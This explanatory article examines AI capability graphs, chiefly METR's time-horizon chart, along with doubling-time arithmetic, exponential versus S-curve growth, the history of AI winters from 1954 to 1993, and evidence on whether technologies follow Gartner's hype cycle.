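# AI hype cycles and how to check a hockey-stick capability graph

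## What capability graphs show and what a hype cycle claims

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through several rounds of high promises, disappointment and lost funding. The periods of reduced funding and interest that follow the disappointment are called AI winters, and histories of the field usually count two major ones, from about 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000. The hype cycle is a claimed pattern in which expectations of a technology overshoot, collapse and then recover. The consultancy Gartner drew the best-known version, which has five phases. Whether a winter happened can mostly be checked against budget records, but the hype cycle is a theory about how such episodes tend to run, so it could be wrong even if every reported winter happened.

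People still call AI overhyped. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argued that a widely reported hacking incident resulted from poor security and that AI companies' mathematical breakthroughs were less novel than they looked. Those complaints are about particular announcements, but many of the larger expectations in the current boom rest on graphs.

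A capability graph plots some measure of what AI systems can do, usually against each system's release date. Many such graphs are shaped like a hockey stick, almost flat for a long time and then rising steeply. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, wrote that among people who consider AI the most important technology of their lifetime, "one chart dominates the discourse". That chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its vertical axis shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

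When METR first published the graph in March 2025, Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that the projected line appears to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that could replace most workers) by 2028. By contrast, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study offers little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

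A technology can improve quickly and still be overhyped, because investors may expect even more of it. A boom can therefore end in heavy losses even if every point on the capability graph was accurate.

### From a single test to a line across years

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems. One of the best known is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, law and genetics. Lee (2026) tracked MMLU scores over time in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 led with 43.9% when the benchmark came out in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%.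 Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

MMLU had reached saturation, meaning the best systems scored so close to the benchmark's maximum that it could no longer distinguish between them. After that, its line stays flat even if the models keep improving.

Researchers respond by building a harder test. Humanity's Last Exam appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026, Lee reported, the leading model had reached 44.7%. Nobody can add these scores to the end of the MMLU line, because no rule converts a percentage on one exam into a percentage on the other. Second Thoughts likewise objected that each benchmark gives its own short curve, and that the curves do not join into a long-term trend.

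METR got around this by grading each task by how long it takes a skilled person. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 could manage tasks that take about two seconds and GPT-5 could manage tasks that take about three hours, a 5,400-fold difference. With a range that wide, the look of the graph depends heavily on the spacing of the vertical axis.

### Why an exponential always seems to bend

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so each tick mark adds the same number, as in 5, 10, 15 (MathBench, *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*). On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the ticks might run 1, 10, 100. The difference matters most for exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by the same factor over equal periods of time.

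Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Sidebar* (2016) uses the example of a company that sells $1,000 worth of goods in its first year and doubles its sales every year after that. In year twelve it sells $2,048,000. On a linear axis that ends at that figure, year eight ($128,000) is at about 6% of the height and year eleven is at half. The curve looks nearly flat for most of its length and then rises steeply, though the growth rate is 100% every year. On a logarithmic axis, the same sales form a straight line.

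Where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on the dates plotted. gui.do's *Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* plots one series, which grows by half every year from 1900 to 2100, over different date ranges. Plotted from 1900 to 1920, it appears to take off after 1915. Plotted from 1920 to 1940, it appears to take off after 1935, and the earlier years that looked so dramatic are no longer on the graph. From 2020 to 2100, little seems to happen until the 2090s, while from 2023 to 2025 the line looks nearly straight.

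Plotting software usually stretches the vertical axis to fit the largest value, which in a growing series is the last one. If the yearly growth factor is *r*, a point *n* years before the right-hand edge sits at 1/*r*ⁿ of the full height. With *r* = 1.5, the curve passes a tenth of the full height 5.7 years before the edge, whatever year the plot ends, so the bend need not mark any event.

The same thing happens with METR's numbers. The highest value in the table that METR (2026) published in January was 320 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On a linear axis that ends at 320 minutes, GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) is 1% of the way up and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) is 19% of the way up, so the take-off seems to fall in 2025. Extending the axis to fit Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with an estimate of 12 hours, lowers Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 8%, back into the flat part, and the take-off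 seems to move towards 2026.

Growth may still change pace, but a linear plot is a bad place to look for the change. On a logarithmic axis, a lasting change in the growth rate appears as a change in slope, and its date stays the same when someone crops the graph. However, a logarithmic axis hides absolute size, because the step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from eight hours to sixteen.

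### Working out a doubling time

The slope of a straight line on a logarithmic axis comes down to one number, the doubling time, in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. Two points are enough to calculate it:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(later value / earlier value)

The average doubling time between two points is the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings, which is ln(later value / earlier value) / ln 2. METR's January table lists GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) at 320 minutes. The ratio is 91.4, and its natural logarithm, 4.52, divided by 0.693 gives about 6.5 doublings. The releases were 986 days apart, so each doubling took about 151 days.

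METR gives 131 days for models since 2023. The estimates differ because the two-point method ignores every model in between, while a regression fits the line closest to all the points. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, hardly more than the March version. A straight line from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would have passed 10 minutes by then. Low points early in the period pull that end of the fitted line down, so it rises more steeply to reach the later models.

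The starting date matters even more:

| Calculation | Doubling time | Implied growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two points, GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 151 days | 5.3-fold |
| METR's regression, models since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR's regression, models since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR's regression, models since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The endpoints are uncertain too. METR's 95% intervals run from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and from 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Pairing the extremes gives doubling times from 112 to 213 days. That range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, since both endpoints are unlikely to be that far off in opposite directions. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, according to the update log of its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The January values are therefore slightly out of date as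 measurements, but they are fine for the arithmetic.

### Curves that start out alike

A doubling time describes the future only if growth stays exponential. Growth could plausibly follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, instead, which starts like an exponential, slows after its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. It could also plausibly be faster than exponential, in which case the doubling time keeps shrinking.

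The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell from an exponential because the ceiling has almost no effect at first. If *y* is the current value, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate, an S-curve grows at the rate *r* × (1 − *y*/*K*). This is 99% of the exponential's rate at 1% of the ceiling and 90% at 10% of the ceiling. The rate halves at half the ceiling, which is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and begins to flatten. Someone with data only up to 10% of the ceiling would need to spot a drop of at most 10% in the growth rate, using points that may each be off by a factor of two. METR warns that when an S-curve is fitted only to its left side, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

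Growth that is faster than exponential can also be hard to tell from exponential growth at first. Suppose the first doubling takes 200 days and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. Two doublings then take 380 days, against 400 for a plain exponential, a difference that would be hard to see in noisy data. Yet infinitely many doublings would be complete within 2,000 days, at which point the curve has no finite value. No real quantity can follow it that far, but a forecaster who picks this shape will expect much more growth, much sooner, than one who picks a plain exponential.

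MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* offers a simple first check, which is to calculate the factor by which a quantity grows from each interval to the next. If the factor stays constant, growth is exponential. If it rises, growth is faster than exponential, and if it falls, growth is slower. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 climb steeply on a linear axis but are not exponential, because their growth factors fall from 4 to 2.25, 1.78 and 1.56. Formally testing the competing curves on METR's data requires more than this check.

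### Four claims inside "the line goes up"

People who point to a rising graph usually make four claims at once, each of which needs its own evidence: the score rose, the ability rose, the rise will continue, and the world will change accordingly.

The claim that the score rose is the easiest to establish, and it looks secure for METR's graph. Individual estimates shifted when METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its testing software. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. But even the ends of the January intervals that give the smallest increase show a 25-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5.

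Whether ability rose by as much is a question of construct validity, or how well a measurement captures what people take it to measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and take up equal space on a logarithmic axis. Some of the rise through the 2-to-30-minute range may reflect the use of human task time as the measure more than improvement in the models.

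The kind of task also matters. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued for some capabilities, but models remained weaker at work that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. A flat line deserves the same caution, because MMLU scores have barely moved since 2024, while time horizons went from minutes to hours.

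The claim that the rise will continue is an extrapolation, the extension of a fitted curve beyond its data. A working month of 160 hours is 30 times Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, or 4.9 doublings. Using two rates from the same METR table, models would reach it in July 2028 at 196.5 days per doubling, or in February 2027 at 88.6 days. thezvi, who expects very fast progress, acknowledges in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in the rate of an exponential can dramatically shift the dates in his own side's forecasts. The original test suite could not have settled which date is right, since METR called its readings above 16 hours unreliable, and One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) also says that the benchmark "ran out".

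METR most explicitly disclaims the last step, from the graph to real-world work. An 8-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the human times are those of someone new to the project, the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR (2026) adds that all its longer tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had nonetheless generalized a finding about software to tasks of all kinds. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the real research tasks AI completes with 80% success are about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 inside OpenAI, far below what the benchmark trend implies. The OpenAI figure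 includes his own upward adjustment, and both figures describe work at AI companies, which may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

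## Promises and funding cuts in AI research, 1954 to 1993

Long before anyone drew capability graphs, AI researchers found that a system could do well on a test and still fail at real work. Four times between 1954 and 1993, researchers solved a small problem, they or their sponsors promised a general solution, and much of the funding later disappeared. These episodes differ more than the usual story suggests, especially in who made the promise and whether the failure caused the cut.

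### Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructed how the program worked. It had a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, six grammar rules and a little over 60 sentences to translate, most of them about organic chemistry. The rules relied on code numbers in the dictionary. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* had two English equivalents, "coal" and "angle", and a code that made the program check the next entry. If that entry was the ending *-a*, the program translated the stem as "angle", and if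 it was *-ya*, as "coal".

That was a real translation decision, but the developers had removed most of the others. No dictionary entry had more than two possible translations, and the rules looked only at neighbouring words. The sample had no negatives, no questions and no sentences with more than one clause. Hutchins thinks the program could have handled more chemistry sentences if they followed the same patterns. The developers had written entries and codes specially for the 20 or so sentences on other subjects, which the reporters liked best.

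Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might translate several languages in important fields in "five, perhaps three, years". Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as 100 rules, only about 17 times the number used for the 60 sentences.

Dostert also wanted the demonstration to attract research money, and in June 1956 it did. The grant tables in *Language and Machines* (1966), the ALPAC committee's review of the field, list Georgetown's first award as $100,000, of which $65,000 came from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The enlarged Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it, so the method that had impressed the reporters was never scaled up.

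The National Academy of Sciences set up ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, in 1964 to advise the agencies funding the research. ALPAC defined machine translation as translation without human editing, and concluded that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, it needed human editors, and the edited text cost more and took slightly longer than an ordinary translation. One system, essentially Georgetown's, translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". In a test with Russian physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower and had 29% lower comprehension than readers of human translations.

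ALPAC printed these newer samples alongside sentences from 1954 and noted that the older ones were more readable. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison perhaps a major flaw, because the 1954 program had to handle only sentences prepared for it, while the later systems worked on unprepared text. A graph of readability over time would have shown a decline even though the technology was becoming more general, because the test had become much harder.

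The committee also found little need for the technology. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Even a much better program would have struggled to justify its cost in that market.

ALPAC put total government spending at $19,806,696. The Department of Defense had paid $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation $6.6 million and the CIA $1.3 million. Hutchins thinks US research on machine translation itself received closer to $12–13 million. ALPAC's total includes what was probably computer development for the Air Force, a linguistics project with little connection to translation, and $59,000 for the committee's own work.

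US funding for machine translation began to fall before the ALPAC report came out in November 1966. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. ALPAC's tables show Air Force support falling from $2,045,000 in fiscal year 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, more than a year before the report was published. Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial US funding for some twenty years, and histories usually say it killed the field, though some projects survived. Nelson (1967) listed the University of Texas and the CIA among the few US institutions still at work, and the Texas project continued until 1975.

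The committee's chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He wrote this statement at the request of reviewers who feared that agencies would take the report as a reason to stop all research in the field, which the committee had not asked for.

### The perceptron, 1958 to 1969

In July 1958 the US Navy, which was funding the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, presented his perceptron to the press. A perceptron is a simple artificial neural network. Its detectors each examine part of a picture. The machine multiplies their signals by weights, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. After a mistake, a learning rule adjusts the weights.

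The demonstration was a simulation on an IBM computer that learned, after about 50 attempts, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its own existence. Rosenblatt predicted, on little evidence, that the perceptron might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages, but he gave no date.

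In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot compute. The standard small example of a limit is a task with two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the machine should answer "yes" only if exactly one of them is 1. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *t* cannot be negative, because the machine has to answer "no" when both inputs are 0. It has to answer "yes" when either input alone is 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine also answers "yes" when both inputs are 1, which is wrong. No weights work for this task, so training cannot find any.

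A detector connected to both inputs would solve this case, but this approach takes more computation as pictures grow. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can determine whether a picture has an odd number of black points only if at least one detector is connected to every point. A perceptron that succeeds at this task on a small grid therefore needs larger detectors, not just more training, to succeed on a large one.

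Neural-network researchers found it hard to get major funding in the 1970s and early 1980s. The book was part of the reason, but many researchers had already moved to programs that manipulated symbols by logical rules, which seemed more promising. This episode has no equivalent of ALPAC's grant tables, so the size of the cut is much harder to check.

The proofs applied to perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that networks with more layers could overcome these limits, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train them. Interest returned in the mid-1980s, when backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributes to the error, came into wide use. Current large language models are many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, and they can translate languages. Rosenblatt's undated prediction has therefore come true in part, though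 with much larger networks than his. Anyone who took the 1969 proofs to apply to neural networks in general was wrong.

### Forecasts of general intelligence and the Lighthill report

Researchers who worked on symbolic programs made bolder forecasts and attached dates to them. Their early successes included the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in mathematical logic, and the General Problem Solver, which applied one method to a range of puzzles. Herbert Simon, who helped create both, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

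In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. He disputed the quotation, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. Simon's forecast is a clearer example of a failed prediction, because he published it under his own name and its deadline passed in 1985.

In the 1960s the US defence research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. In Britain the Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside the field, for an independent view. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey, with several replies, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

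Lighthill saw respectable, if disappointing, progress in industrial automation and in computer models of the nervous system. His main target was the work meant to connect the two, which he called "building robots", meaning machines or programs that imitate a range of human abilities without doing a useful job. He thought this work was failing, and that without it AI was hardly a single field. He also quoted 1972 letters from respected scientists, who told him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He suggested checking such predictions against how earlier ones had turned out.

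Lighthill's main technical explanation was the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. A program with *n* choices at each of *r* steps has *n*ʳ possible paths. With 10 choices per step, a 5-step problem has 100,000 paths, and a computer can search them all. A 20-step problem has 10²⁰ paths, which would take about 3,200 years to search at a billion paths a second. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three more steps in the same time. Faster computers would therefore not help much, and success on short puzzles was weak evidence about long ones.

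The programs that did well used human knowledge of a narrow subject to avoid most of the search. One of Lighthill's examples was DENDRAL, which used detailed knowledge of chemistry to work out molecular structures from mass-spectrometer data. Another was chess, where the best programs played like experienced amateurs and relied on humans to specify what made a position good.

Lighthill also addressed Terry Winograd's program at MIT, which could discuss coloured blocks on a simulated table in ordinary English and had recently revived optimism about the field. He called it brilliant, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the program from being extended to a much wider world.

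Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist whose reply the council printed with the survey, objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years. Much of their work was about heuristics, rules of thumb that reduce the number of paths a program has to search. Sutherland called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could cope with large bodies of knowledge "almost an act of faith", since nobody could yet know how well heuristics would work. He also argued that the failure of the wilder forecasts was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved. That is a fair defence of the research, though a funder who had paid for the forecast result would still have reason to complain.

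McCarthy, who worked on AI at Stanford University, argued in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had missed the point of the field, which was to study problem solving itself, apart from any application or how brains do it. Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that those systems depended on radio signals and a clear, straight runway, and that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows and potholes would need AI. He thought driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would also need AI and was even harder, and he admitted that AI techniques were not nearly ready to solve that problem fully.

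McCarthy conceded that the inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with specific dates that turned out wrong, and he wished that they would express their hopes more cautiously. He also complained about papers that announced a program had done something new without explaining how it worked, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. He himself had bet £250 that chess programs would get well beyond amateur level by 1978. He lost when David Levy, an international master, beat the leading program that year. A computer first won a match against the reigning world champion 19 years later.

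Lighthill's forecasts have a mixed record. He reported a general view that systems able to learn and organise a large body of knowledge would not arrive in the 20th century, and they did not. But he also wrote that recognising handwritten characters seemed "completely out of reach", and computers now do it routinely. He judged the methods of 1972 better than he predicted what later methods could do, and he deliberately said nothing about the period after 2000.

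The survey badly damaged confidence in AI in Britain, including at the Science Research Council, for almost a decade. Research continued at only a few universities, among them Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme.

The American cuts had partly different causes. In 1969, three years before Lighthill wrote, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the defence agency to fund research with a military mission rather than undirected basic research. AI laboratories then had to show that their work would soon produce useful military technology. The roboticist Hans Moravec also blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised the agency too much and then promised even more in their next proposal because they felt unable to promise less.

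The best-known American funding cut is hard to reconstruct. DARPA hoped for a system that would respond to a pilot's spoken commands, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that recognised speech only when the words came in a particular order. The usual account is that DARPA felt cheated and cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract in 1974. Yet Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems in 1976, at the end of DARPA's five-year speech programme, so the break cannot have been as complete as that account implies. Commercial speech recognition systems later used techniques from the same team, and the market for them reached $4 billion by 2001.

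### Expert systems and the national programmes of the 1980s

The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. They relied on detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, the approach Lighthill had found most successful. The first commercial expert system, XCON, came from Carnegie Mellon and helped Digital Equipment Corporation configure its customers' computer orders. By one estimate, it saved the company $40 million over six years. This was much better evidence than a staged demonstration because XCON did real work for a paying customer, but it did only one narrow job.

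Corporations were spending over a billion dollars on AI by 1985, most of it on in-house departments. Companies such as Symbolics sold them Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most American AI researchers used.

Governments were aiming at something more general. Japan's Fifth Generation project set out to build a new kind of computer for machine reasoning. Britain responded with the Alvey programme, and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative. The Department of Defense spent $1 billion on the initiative between 1983 and 1993. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote its history, said its planners envisaged a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". By 1985 the initiative had 92 projects under way at 60 institutions.

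Some researchers thought that the enthusiasm for AI in business would end badly. The term "AI winter" comes from the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where a panel that included Roger Schank and John McDermott discussed the danger of one. The term was modelled on "nuclear winter" and described a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers would spread to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. Schank had lived through the cuts of the 1970s and thought that the enthusiasm in business was out of control.

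The collapse began three years later, though it did not follow the predicted chain very closely. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars, disappeared within a year. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had become powerful enough to run Lisp well, and they cost less, so customers could stop buying AI hardware without giving up their AI programs. Hardware makers' revenue was thus a poor measure of AI's abilities during both the boom and the collapse.

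The weaknesses of expert systems did more damage to the promise. By the early 1990s, even early successes such as XCON had become too expensive to maintain. The programs could not learn, so people had to update the rules by hand, and the programs could make absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. One difficulty, the qualification problem, is that a rule about the real world has more exceptions than anyone can write down in advance. For example, the rule that a car starts when the driver turns the key holds only if the battery is charged, the tank has fuel, the cable is intact and so on.

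Also in 1987, Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing and made deep cuts to its AI research. He wanted to fund the most promising technologies and did not think AI was the next wave. The wider initiative continued until 1993, so the cuts largely shifted money from AI to other parts of the programme. Strategic Computing never produced a machine that thought like a human, and the Fifth Generation project also missed its original goals.

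Strategic Computing did produce useful results. Its self-driving land vehicle laid groundwork for later driverless cars. By one often-repeated estimate, DART, a logistics planning program introduced in 1991, had saved enough by 1995 to repay 30 years of DARPA's AI funding. That estimate depends on what military planning would have cost without DART, which is hard to know. Still, a program can fail at its main goal and be worth its cost, which a count of missed promises doesn't show.

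### Success on small, chosen problems

In all four episodes, people inferred a general ability from success on a small set of chosen problems. This inference can fail when the chosen problems are easier than the rest, as when the Georgetown group left out negatives and questions. A fairer choice of problems would have exposed that weakness.

Testing on a fair sample of problems is not enough if difficulty rises much faster than problem size. Someone could test a search program on a random sample of 5-step puzzles, get a perfect score and still learn almost nothing about how it would do on 20-step ones. Expert systems had a similar problem, though it grew more slowly. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 rule pairs that could conflict, while one with 1,000 rules has 499,500. Most of these pairs will be harmless, but someone has to find the ones that conflict.

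Pierce wrote in the statement that accompanied ALPAC's report that miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive". He argued that researchers would meet the real problems only when their grammars, dictionaries and text collections exceeded a certain size. He therefore recommended work on a fairly large scale, at up to $700,000 a year per institution.

Sceptics can make a similar mistake by concluding that a task is impossible because one decade's methods and computers failed at it. Lighthill's arithmetic about blind search was correct, for instance, but he could not have used it to predict how well later programs would learn which paths to ignore.

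### How deep the winters were

The historian Thomas Haigh argues that there was no broad AI winter in the 1970s. He counted members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. Membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, the year of the Lighthill report, when it stood at 1,241. By mid-1978, near the end of what people usually call the first winter, SIGART had 3,500 members, or one in eleven ACM members.

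These figures are strong evidence against a general loss of interest, but they are little evidence about funding. Joining a society costs far less than running a laboratory, so membership could grow while large grants shrank. The two accounts are also fairly compatible, because the cuts fell mainly on the largest laboratories and projects, which by 1975 employed only a small fraction of the people in the field. The leaders of those laboratories were prominent, and their memories have probably shaped the usual story more than the experience of other researchers has.

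The causes of the cuts varied at least as much as their depth. Unmet promises played some part in every episode, but other causes included a law about military research, a surplus of human translators, cheaper workstations and a new office director with different priorities. A funding cut alone is therefore weak evidence that the technology had stopped improving. The term "AI winter" dates from 1984, and applying it to the earlier cuts makes them look more alike than they were.

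## Whether AI booms follow a regular cycle

Two AI winters are too few to establish a regular cycle. They began about 13 years apart, in 1974 and 1987. Repeating that gap would put the start of new winters in about 2000, 2013 and 2026, but the second winter ended in roughly 2000, and in 2013 money was flowing into deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Gartner's hype cycle is a looser theory that predicts the order of events but mostly leaves their timing open.

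### Gartner's curve

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first hype cycle for a report in 1995. According to Out-Law News, technology planners asked her for an update the following year, and Gartner has published new versions ever since. Most of the charts show many technologies at different points along one curve.

Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) describes five phases. An "innovation trigger", such as a breakthrough or product launch, first gets people talking. At the "peak of inflated expectations", there is still more hype than proof. In the "trough of disillusionment", early users report poor performance and low returns. On the "slope of enlightenment", some users start to benefit and others work out how to adapt the technology to their needs. On the "plateau of productivity", the technology goes mainstream.

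Parts of the hype cycle can be measured. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), the company's own guide, put adoption at often well below 5% of the potential market at the start of the slope and at about 30% at the start of the plateau. The guide labelled the vertical axis "visibility", and Gartner now says that it measures expectations, but neither version gives a unit. Counting news stories, surveying managers and tracking share prices might each produce a different curve. The guide adds that every technology has its own scale, so a specialised one at its peak may get less attention than a popular one gets at other stages.

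Gartner's analysts place each technology on the hype cycle curve by consensus. Early on they rely mainly on how much hype it gets, and later they give more weight to its maturity and adoption. A technology can therefore move along the first half of the curve because journalists lost interest, and along the second half because the product improved. It can also occupy different positions for different uses. In 2003 Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the "slope of enlightenment" for call centres and in the "trough of disillusionment" for desktop computers.

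The guide also lists exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough, "phoenix" technologies repeatedly go through enthusiasm and disillusionment, "ghost" technologies get stuck in the trough, and others become extinct. Linden and Fenn classed AI as a phoenix. Technologies do follow all these paths, but with so many exceptions, hardly any history could count against the model. To make a real forecast, an analyst would have to say in advance which path a technology will take.

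Defenders of the curve usually say it is only a rule of thumb for managers. Fenn later called it "really an observation", in remarks quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022). The 2003 guide describes it as an educational tool and recommends other methods for choosing between technologies. It mainly advises companies not to buy something just because it is fashionable, or dismiss it just because early versions disappointed. This advice is sensible even if few technologies follow the whole curve, because it assumes only that publicity is a poor guide to usefulness. However, a manager who waits in the trough for the slope to begin is making the stronger assumption that a recovery will come.

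Gartner's guide says the hype cycle leads people to expect that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology* credits a 1999 chart with predicting both the dot-com bust and the later recovery of online business. Even if the chart did predict both, one successful forecast is weak evidence without a count of the forecasts that failed.

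### How many technologies complete the cycle

Gartner's old charts can be used to check how many technologies followed the hype cycle, because analysts placed each technology on them before anyone knew what would happen to it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, tracked technologies through the energy and utility charts from 2003 to 2009 and found inconsistencies in both the theory and the charts. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, reviewed the research and searched Gartner's records for technologies that had gone through the cycle. They also found a poor fit, but still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth studying.

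Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) after looking for a retrospective on the main emerging-technologies chart and finding none. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the chart's predictions had held up "not that well". Of the more than 200 technologies he counted, only a handful had appeared early and then moved along the curve roughly as expected. More than 50 appeared for a single year and never came back. The charts also missed several technologies that became important.

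These studies partly test the analysts' judgement. A technology could follow the hype cycle without Gartner noticing, or disappear from the chart because an analyst renamed it. The Economist avoided some of this problem in August 2024 by tracing breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

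Together these estimates give a rough breakdown of every 100 technologies. If the 20 that complete the cycle are the four in ten that climb out of the trough, then about 50 entered it and about 30 of those never recover. The remaining 50 never go through a trough, either because they spread without one or because they never got that far. This assumes that every technology that recovers also reaches widespread use. If some don't, more than 50 must have entered the trough.

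The cycle seems more common than this partly because of survivorship bias. People remember the internet as overhyped and then successful because they still use it, but few can name a technology that failed in 1998. The first Gartner chart included "emergent computing", which has since dropped out of public view. Anyone who looked only at the 20 survivors in the breakdown above would conclude that every trough ends in recovery, when the actual rate is 40%. AI has already recovered twice, but that doesn't guarantee it would recover again.

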